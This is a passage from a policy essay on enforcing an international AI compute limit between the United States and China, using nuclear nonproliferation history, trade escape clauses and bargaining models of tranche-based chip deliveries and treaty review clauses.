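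The two presidents then began visiting each other's secret sites. In 1991 their countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites for the agency. Later that year both countries agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

They accepted these inspections without dismantling their ability to enrich. The Belfer Center's *Laser and gas centrifuge enrichment* lists small plants in both countries. By 2008 both also belonged to the NSG and were helping to set the suppliers' rules they had once evaded.

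In Brazil and Argentina, reciprocity and inspections replaced supply leverage, and they probably worked because neither country had much reason to want a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The two countries' civilian presidents wanted better relations with each other and more control over their armed forces. In 1990 Brazil's president publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test.

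Suppliers also still had some leverage. West German companies were building reactors in both countries, and in 1990 the German government announced that it would require full safeguards in new nuclear contracts. Earlier controls may have helped too by slowing the two programmes, which would have given civilian governments time to take over before the military had a weapon.

Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After a dispute with Brazil over access, the IAEA accepted a compromise in 2004 that let inspectors check the uranium without a full view of the machines. Chinese and American chipmakers would probably demand similar limits on what inspectors could see.

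### South Africa

South Africa developed its own method of enriching uranium and used it to build six bombs. The United States had cut off fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, but the country had enough uranium and expertise to continue. According to Brands, American pressure did help keep it from openly revealing its weapons.

After F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, his government closed the enrichment plant that had made the bomb material, dismantled the weapons and joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors then compared production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had hidden any. The highly enriched uranium stayed in the country under safeguards.

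South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons as its circumstances changed. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola under a 1988 agreement, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation as he negotiated an end to apartheid, and some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Broad sanctions over apartheid may have mattered more than nuclear export controls. No supplier could have counted on any of this when South Africa started enriching uranium. A compute limit that depended on a similar change of government in Beijing or Washington would be risky.

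### Enforcement by both superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted more nuclear states. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that cooperation between the two superpowers made the NPT effective. In their model, most states comply voluntarily because they prefer that neither they nor their neighbours have the bomb. A few would build one anyway. Coercing these states is feasible only because there are so few of them, and the superpowers have to do it together, since otherwise one could exploit the other's restraint.

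Coe and Vaynman support the argument with archival evidence and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. They argue that the superpowers cooperated because both had seen allies become harder to control after getting the bomb, as France and China did. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, is not convinced and puts more weight on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and on the danger both superpowers faced once each could destroy the other.

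On either account, supply leverage was not enough without shared interest. Voluntary compliance also depends on whether states expect others to comply. Kaplow (2014) argues that states judge an agreement partly by its track record, and that this record matters most when they accepted limits in return for the same restraint from others. A compute limit would start without a track record. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the cooperation that supported the nuclear regime.

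The United States and China might cooperate in a similar way to keep other countries from exceeding a compute limit, but this would not restrain the United States or China itself.

### How chips differ

Enriched uranium is used mainly in reactors and weapons, and a country can have nuclear electricity while buying its fuel abroad. Businesses use AI chips for many purposes, from drug research to advertising, so restraint would cost the economy more, and inspectors would have many more legitimate sites to check.

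Bomb material is also easier to define. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of making a bomb. That figure is based on physics and changes little, whereas a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP has no such basis and becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

Chip factories are easier to control than centrifuge plants. A small centrifuge plant might cost $20 million and be hard to spot by satellite. The Soviet Union opened its first one in 1957, and Kemp reports that the United States learned of its centrifuge plants only 34 years later. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and needs equipment that few companies can make. Suppliers should therefore keep their leverage over chips longer than they did over simple centrifuges, and inspectors should be less likely to miss a factory. The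 basic centrifuge design has also changed little since the 1960s, which gave other countries time to catch up, whereas the best chips keep improving. However, a rival could still break a low compute limit with older chips.

Nuclear controls differ most from a compute limit in how they treat the leading states. The NPT let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals while its other members agreed to go without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their missiles and warheads, but each kept thousands of weapons. A compute limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose would stop the United States and China at once from advancing a technology that both are trying to lead.

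Most of the states that gave in to pressure over their nuclear programs were also much weaker than the country applying it. Kemp notes that pressure worked mainly on states that relied on an opponent of proliferation for their security, such as South Korea and Taiwan. China does not rely on the United States in this way. Its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union, which never needed American uranium but still signed arms limits. Those agreements depended on both sides showing restraint and on each being able to monitor the other with its own satellites.

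## Trading chips for lasting commitments while dependence lasts

The nuclear suppliers had little left to bargain with by the time they made terms with India. A chip supplier could use its leverage early, an approach called front-loading. It would deliver chips or relax controls while the rival still depends on it, in exchange for steps that are hard for the rival to undo. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed such a deal for a compute limit, so what follows is an inference from bargaining theory.

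The theory favours an early exchange because the threat of a cutoff loses value each year. An offer of 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal about 11% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but less than 1% of what Huawei might make in 2030 on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions. An early concession can also save a deal that would otherwise fail. In the two-period example, waiting was worth at most 1.2 to the supplier and breaking off was worth 1.3, so a concession still worth 0.1 to the supplier in the second period would have made up the difference.

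This trade is risky because the supplier cannot recall delivered chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in the months before November 2026. Running at 40% of their peak speed, which is the same as the H100's, 10,000 H200s could reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about three days. Delivered chips also help the rival catch up in AI. The harm fades over several years as the chips become outdated, but a breakout might need only months.

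### What the rival could give

A rival could offer at least five kinds of commitment. The table runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Commitment | How the rival could undo it | What the supplier would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic law capping training runs | Amend it or stop enforcing it | Little beyond a public record of the promise |
| Inspectors at chip factories | Expel them within days | Production records up to that day |
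| A declared inventory of accelerators | Stop updating it | The original list, which goes out of date |
| Chips concentrated in monitored sites | Move them out over weeks or months | Known locations, and some warning of a move |
| Data centres built for inspection | Rebuild them or build others, probably over a year or more | Known buildings with a known power supply |

Some commitments leave a lasting physical change, while others lapse as soon as cooperation stops. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included both. Iran removed the core of its Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, and it put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage. After the United States left the agreement, Iran installed more centrifuges and removed inspectors' cameras, but it could not reuse the old reactor core.

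A physical change is useful only to the extent that it is hard to work around. North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in 2008 and restarted the reactor five years later with a different cooling system.

None of the five commitments in the table would physically disable anything, the way concrete disabled the reactor at Arak. A data centre built for inspection can train any model once the inspectors have left. The commitments would mostly leave behind knowledge of where the chips are and how much power the sites can draw, which would still be useful because it shortens the detection lag. A physical restraint would require the rival to give up accelerators or chipmaking machines, and China has spent too much on them to do that lightly.

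A law is the weakest of the five in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party and could not hold its leaders to a cap. But a law might still create a regulator with its own staff and records, which would make a violation harder to organise in secret.

### Delivery in four tranches

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who don't trust each other can split a large exchange into small ones, so that neither risks much at a time. A supplier could offer 400,000 H100-equivalents in four tranches of 100,000, releasing each tranche only after inspectors verify that the rival has taken the step required for it.

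Each tranche is worth 3 to the rival and costs the supplier 2, because it strengthens a competitor. Each step costs the rival 1. A step is worth 4 to the supplier if cooperation lasts, and less if cooperation ends:

| Tranche | Step the rival takes first | Value to the supplier if cooperation lasts | Value left if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its accelerators | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Moves its large clusters into monitored sites | 4 | 2 |
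| 3 | Opens new data centres built for inspection | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Admits inspectors to its chip factories | 4 | 0 |

These numbers are invented and exclude the rival's loss from the compute limit itself. If both sides finish and cooperation lasts, the supplier gains 16 − 8 = 8 and the rival gains 12 − 4 = 8.

Now suppose the rival stops after tranche two and sends the inspectors home. The supplier has given up 4 and keeps knowledge worth 3, so it is 1 worse off than if it had never started. The rival keeps 200,000 chips and is 4 ahead, but it misses out on another 4 from the last two tranches.

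If the supplier stops at that point, the rival will presumably end the inspections, and both sides finish with the same totals. The rival also suffers a loss not counted in the totals, because a hostile government now knows where its chips are and could sabotage them. Both sides therefore have good reason to continue past the halfway point.

The last tranche is the hardest to enforce. The rival can gain at least as much by abandoning the limit after tranche four as after tranche three, and it will have another 100,000 chips. By then the supplier has no more deliveries to withhold. If the rival abandons the limit, the supplier has given up 8 for steps that are now worth 5. A supplier that expects this will keep the last tranche even after inspectors have entered the factories. If the rival expects the supplier to cheat in this way, it will not let the inspectors in.

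Tranche three then becomes the last, but the exchange need not collapse. Delivering that tranche lowers the supplier's payoff by 2 and secures something worth 2 even if the rival quits, so the supplier loses nothing by delivering it. A cautious supplier would size every tranche this way. It would give 50,000 chips for the inventory, 100,000 for each of the next two steps and none for the factory inspectors. It would then break even if the rival quit after the last delivery, and gain 7 if cooperation lasted. The rival would still gain 4.5.

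In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) found a related pattern in a general model where neither side can take back what it has given. Cooperation builds slowly, and if payoffs change smoothly, it stops short of the best level no matter how patient the two sides are.

One-time deliveries therefore cannot secure permanent access to chip factories, although inspectors will need that access most once the rival makes its own chips. The supplier would have to offer something ongoing in exchange, such as servicing for lithography machines. It could also replace some of the chips with rented computing in data centres outside China, which the supplier can switch off at once. Because the supplier can do this, the rival would offer less for rented computing than for chips it owns.

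### The H200 episode

The United States has already offered China more chips than this example assumes, but it asked for money in return. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, and the government's share rose to 25%. The government collects this share as a tariff, which Nvidia pays when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

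The new policy took effect in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials began judging each licence application for the H200 and similar chips separately, instead of presuming they would refuse it. Exporters had to show that sales would not delay American orders and that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to US customers. Buyers had to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the existing restrictions on military use still applied.

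None of these conditions limits the AI that a buyer may train. The official reason for the sales was that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

Washington had a way to discuss terms with the buyers. Alibaba and ByteDance proposed changes to the draft licence conditions through Nvidia, according to a congressional summary cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But companies can only accept conditions on their own purchases, so a national compute limit would need a promise from Beijing.

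Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that from December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If most were H200s, they had about as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Few H200 chips reached China at first. In late February, an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026)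 also described deliveries as negligible.

Beijing was restricting imports of the chips. CNA cites a July report that officials would let companies buy a limited number for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

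Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. Its interim chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

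The quarter's sales come to only $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, far below any plausible price, so the stockpile estimate may be too high or Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales elsewhere. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive on 23 November. Two days later, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* still described access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain.

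Burnham (2025) complained in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* that Washington was getting little for chips that China did not even want. Later events support only part of that. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, though their government worries about depending on them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking roughly $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

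Beijing lets companies use American chips for the most demanding work while it builds up domestic supply, which Bresnick (2026) calls a portfolio approach in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. It has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. A buyer that hedges this way will concede less for each delivery, because it is already planning to do without later ones.

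The sales may also have made a later exchange harder. Beijing has little reason to accept inspections in return for chips that Washington recently offered for a 25% payment. Bauerle Danzman argues that the administration has weakened the agencies that make and enforce export rules, leaving itself free to strike individual deals. That freedom would help a president start delivering chips in installments, but it would give the rival less reason to expect the later shipments.

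### Acting early or withholding chips

The November rule on remote access has made American computing scarcer in China, so an offer to relax it might now win more from China than the H200 did. Tencent's president said that losing access "sets everyone back in China", and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times. But a scholar who advises the Chinese government told the newspaper that he saw the restrictions as giving China time to develop its own industry. If he is right, the restrictions will also shorten the time in which the United States can make an attractive offer.

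China Focus gives another reason to hurry. Only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, and most have close ties to their governments. According to the essay, a rule negotiated now would bind them but might not in five years, once companies have built international networks they could use to avoid it. This reason does not depend on chip supply, so it would still apply if China became self-sufficient sooner than expected.

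Opponents of chip sales answer that China will use whatever it gets against the United States. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Bresnick points out that the military can benefit without owning the chips. Its procurement documents repeatedly mention DeepSeek. Once DeepSeek has trained a model on Nvidia hardware, companies and agencies can run it anywhere. Counting chips at a monitored site would not prevent this, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips were training.

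Like Rhodium Group, Bresnick expects Beijing to subsidise its own chipmakers whether or not sales continue, so he doubts that withholding chips would speed up China's self-sufficiency much. He would use the controls to gain time, and he accepts that some chips will be smuggled past them.

China's dependence may also last longer than advocates of an early deal assume. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that controls on chipmaking equipment and memory had kept SMIC and CXMT from producing the key components of AI chips at scale. If that continues, the supplier can wait for better terms. But this is mainly an argument for keeping the equipment controls, which a supplier could do while trading chips, because finished accelerators add to China's computing power without helping its factories make more.

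Withholding all chips would slow China down, but it would not produce an inventory of China's chips, inspections or a limit on its compute. Withholding is still the better choice if China will offer only a law or a promise to admit inspectors, because it could cancel either once it had the chips. An early trade makes more sense if China first moves its chips to known sites and the supplier gives no more in return than knowing those sites would be worth if the deal later collapsed.

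American politics might not allow even that. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). If Congress could stop deliveries after the second tranche, Beijing would want most of the chips at the start, when Washington would have received the least in return.

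## Sunset, review and adjustment clauses

An early exchange sets its terms while the rival still depends on foreign chips, and one side will want different terms once that dependence ends. Negotiators can prepare by writing rules for changing the terms into the agreement. Treaties do this in five ways.

| Device | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date, or sunset clause | Ends the obligations on a set day unless the parties renew them | Fear of being stuck with bad terms |
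| Scheduled renegotiation | Brings the parties back to the table on set dates | Changes that nobody can foresee |
| Automatic adjustment formula | Changes a number by a rule, without new talks | Changes that everyone expects, such as better algorithms |
| Escape clause | Lets a party exceed the limit for a while, at a price | A short crisis at home |
| Withdrawal clause with notice | Lets a party leave after a warning period | Sudden exits |

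A state that expects to grow stronger has a special interest in these clauses. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that such a state gives something up when it accepts rules that make leaving difficult, so it will ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. By that reasoning, China would demand more in return for a permanent compute limit than for a five-year one.

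### Why states sign for limited periods

States often choose short agreements, even though these may look like weak commitments. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. *Networked Nonproliferation* cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, averaging five years.

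*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses a model to explain why states agree to limited terms. The states do not know how an agreement will divide the gains, so they sign for a limited time, learn from experience and then renegotiate. This approach becomes more attractive as uncertainty grows, but less attractive with more noise, meaning variation in results that the agreement did not cause, because the parties learn less from each period. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements. End dates were more common where uncertainty was high and states disliked risk, and less common where limited terms were burdensome.

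Nobody knows how fast Chinese chipmaking will improve, which favours setting a short term for a compute limit. But after three years it might be hard to tell whether the limit or something else had slowed AI development.

Coffee export quotas changed as power shifted among producers. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the limited term made a deal possible, because each country could accept its quota if it lasted only a few years. Later agreements changed the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

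The coffee quotas collapsed in 1989, when the members could not agree on new ones. Koremenos regards the end of the cartel as a success because coffee prices had stabilised and the United States no longer needed to support Latin American economies against communism. But a compute limit might have to outlast the political reasons for signing it.

### The price of an escape clause

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries whose governments face unpredictable pressure to protect their own companies from imports. If their trade agreement has no escape clause, a severe surge in this pressure makes a government break the agreement, and cooperation ends. An escape clause lets the government raise its trade barriers temporarily, accept a penalty and return to the agreement.

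Governments will use an escape clause constantly if the penalty for using it is too low, and will prefer to leave the agreement if the penalty is too high. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had an escape clause that entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation. Countries invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping rules, which were easier to invoke, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

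The compliance condition shows what penalty might work for compute. Suppose again that the rival gets 3 per period if it complies, 5 in the period when it exceeds the limit, and 2 per period after the response. It gives each period's payoff 0.75 times the weight of the previous period's. Losing the agreement then lowers its payoff by 1 in every later period, a total loss worth 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 today.

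In an ordinary period, the rival would gain 2 by exceeding the limit, which is less than it would lose if the agreement ended, so it complies. If a crisis raises that gain to 4, it breaks the agreement. An escape clause that let the rival exceed the limit in return for a penalty between 2 and 3 would prevent the break. The penalty would exceed the rival's gain in an ordinary period, but in a crisis the rival would rather accept the penalty than lose the agreement.

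The range of workable penalties disappears as supply leverage fades. If the rival's payoff after the response rises from 2 to 2.5, the rival loses only 1.5 when the agreement ends. A penalty high enough to discourage routine use of the clause would then exceed the rival's loss from leaving.

Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses, and suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises there. Compute is closer to trade, because many companies use accelerators and would lobby for exceptions. Other states would also struggle to judge whether a claimed crisis was real. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study this problem in trade agreements where each government has private information about the pressure it faces.

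A government can remove a tariff after a year, but a prohibited training run leaves behind a model that people can copy and keep using. An escape clause therefore suits a limit on the stock of accelerators better than a limit on training runs. A state could exceed its stock limit for a year and compensate by accepting a lower ceiling afterwards.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other countries gave its restrictions different end dates.

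| Restriction on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges of an early type enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years |

Monitoring would therefore have outlasted the limits on enrichment. Critics objected that Iran could wait out the limits and then legally build a large enrichment industry. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that after about 13 years the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. Supporters answered that the deal gained time and that the monitoring would still give warning.

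The deal also let any participating state trigger a "snapback" of UN sanctions by notifying the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they could with new sanctions.

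The snapback did not stop Trump from withdrawing the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restoring American sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after that, then exceeded them in steps, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognise its right to do so because it had left the deal. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, use the Iran deal as an example of the risk that a new government will not honour its predecessor's agreements.

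Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They offered to delay it if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No agreement followed, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. In October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

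The snapback restored the penalties on Iran but not the limits. Iran had already restricted inspections after Israeli and American air strikes in June, and inspectors could no longer verify its roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In November 2026, "No winners in nuclear war" in *Gulf News* still listed a war involving Iran among the crises facing world leaders.

A compute agreement could copy the voting rule, so that chip controls would return automatically unless both leading states agreed to keep them suspended. But this would restore only whatever leverage the supplier still had.

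### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

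Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause for suspension, so Russia in effect gave itself an escape clause with no agreed consequence for using it. The United States responded by withholding its own treaty data. Even so, both countries said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

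Putin offered in 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. The Trump administration preferred a new agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

No binding agreement replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that negotiators wanted new talks to begin quickly and had agreed to restore military contacts. But in August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее»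 стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not commit to a treaty.

The expiry date gave Washington a chance to demand a better agreement, and the existing limits lapsed while it waited for one. A compute agreement could avoid this gap by keeping the old terms in force until the parties agreed on new ones. That would make the limit more stable, but whichever side preferred the old terms could then refuse to negotiate.

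States can also make a fixed-term treaty permanent. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which the United States had wanted from the start. The remaining occasions for bargaining are review conferences every five years, which need consensus to adopt a final document. SWP (2026), a German research institute, finds that disputes routinely prevent that consensus. Regular reviews therefore do not guarantee change.

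### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the reduction of a chemical already on the list without new ratification by national parliaments. Members must circulate the proposed "adjustment" six months before a meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member, normally six months after formal notice.

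Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a nearly complete phase-out by 1996. Members have so far made these decisions by consensus.

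A technical body could similarly lower a training compute threshold quickly, while a new kind of restriction would need the governments' full approval. But the ozone adjustments became easier as companies found substitutes for CFCs, and they did not require a rising power to give up a military or economic advantage. A country that opposed a tighter compute threshold would have a stronger reason to leave than one that opposed an ozone adjustment.

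### A trigger based on domestic chip output

An agreement could allow renegotiation when the rival's verified domestic chip output passes a set share of its needs. Suppose the rival may add 2 million H100-equivalents a year from all sources. Inspectors would certify how many it makes at home without foreign memory, for which they would need a reliable count inside its factories. Once the certified number passed 1 million, either side could demand new terms.

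Based on Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei, the share would be about a quarter in 2026 and would reach half around 2028. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output would then grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, from 1 million to at least 12 million by 2030. At that rate, output would nearly double in the six months that inspectors might need to certify a figure.

The rival can also influence the number that the trigger depends on, which is a larger difficulty. In the two-period example, suppose reopening the terms raises the rival's share from 0.3 to 0.6 per period. Reaching the trigger one period early gains the rival 0.3, so it has a reason to rush its factories or exaggerate their output. If reopening the terms instead brings only stricter inspections that lower the rival's payoff by 0.1 per period, it has a reason to hide production or stop just below the trigger.

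The supplier could combine both changes so that the new burdens cancel out the new benefits. The rival would then have no reason to manipulate the count, but it would still leave, because it would get only 0.3 when it could secure 0.6 on its own. So a clause that keeps terms in line with power has to reward the rival for becoming more powerful.

The weaker side may also refuse to sign until its position improves, as China does in nuclear arms control. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and that China insists they make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. Fox News cites a projection that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, so waiting could bring it better terms.

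A time-limited agreement makes waiting less attractive to the rival. If the example runs for five periods without discounting, a permanent deal at 0.3 per period gives the rival 1.5 in total. If it refuses any deal in the first period, it gets 0.2 then and 0.6 in each of the other four, for a total of 2.6. A one-period deal followed by new terms gives it 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.7, so it should sign. This holds only if the deal does not slow its chipmaking or expose its factories in a way that weakens its later position.

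Rosendorff and Milner make a similar point about escape clauses. They cite Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over a lasting agreement because its terms will affect them for longer. If a state can later change or escape the terms, the first bargain matters less.

A fixed calendar gives the rival less to manipulate, because the review dates don't depend on what inspectors count. The rival could still rush to build factories before a review to negotiate from a stronger position. The reviews may also be badly timed. If they were held in 2027 and 2030, the terms could stay the same while Huawei's output grew more than tenfold. Yearly reviews would reduce that risk, but each one would give both sides a chance to threaten to leave the agreement.

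For a first agreement, scheduled reviews seem better than reviews triggered by factory counts, because they work even if the counts are poor. Holding reviews every year or two, with the old terms in force in the meantime, would limit the damage from a bad forecast. Negotiators could still use the inspectors' figures in the talks, but the figures wouldn't automatically trigger them.

### Falling compute needs

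A compute limit would need adjustment even if nobody's bargaining position changed. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the threshold that holds capability constant is:

threshold after t years = initial threshold / 3^t

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years and to 10^22 after 4.2 years. The small clusters that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites could perform 10^22 FLOP within weeks. If restrictions on research slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.3, the limit would take about 17.5 years to fall to 10^22.

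An automatic formula could lower the limit on schedule, but it would have to assume a rate of progress. If the formula assumed a factor of three a year when the true factor was two, the limit after three years would be about 3.4 times stricter than intended. Tests of new models would be a better guide to how far the limit should fall.

Scher and colleagues propose combining tests with regular reviews. A Coalition Technical Body would evaluate models trained within the limits and could revise the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. Amendments to the main text would require the Council's consensus, so at first both the United States and China would have to agree. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues accept that this interval may need to be shorter, since at the assumed rate of progress compute needs would fall by a factor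 of 27 between conferences.

Falling compute needs also make older chips more useful for breaking a limit. At the same rate, 1 million H100-equivalents in 2030 could train a model that would have required 27 million in 2027. A trigger that counted only new chips would not account for this.

### Leaving the draft treaty

The draft treaty has no expiry date. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses similar wording but requires only 90 days' notice.

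A state leaving the treaty would first have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control abroad or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would check that it could no longer build AI systems above the treaty's limits. After it left, other parties could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that these exit duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

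Under these terms, a country with its own chip industry would lose a great deal by withdrawing lawfully. But a state that wants to withdraw in order to build more powerful AI has little reason to surrender the chips it needs. It could announce its exit, keep the chips and train past the 10^24 FLOP threshold long before the notice period ended. Its refusal to surrender the chips would at least warn the other countries.

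Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several parties renew the chips' licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries. Each option would help only if it still worked after the owner stopped cooperating, and a state that makes its own chips could try to build some chips without these controls.

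Adjustment clauses can keep an agreement's terms in line with what each side could secure on its own, but they cannot make a state comply with terms it no longer wants. A withdrawal clause may give that state a lawful way to leave. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and by the end of 1936 the treaty's limits on warships no longer bound any of its five members.

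## Reciprocal limits on both leading states

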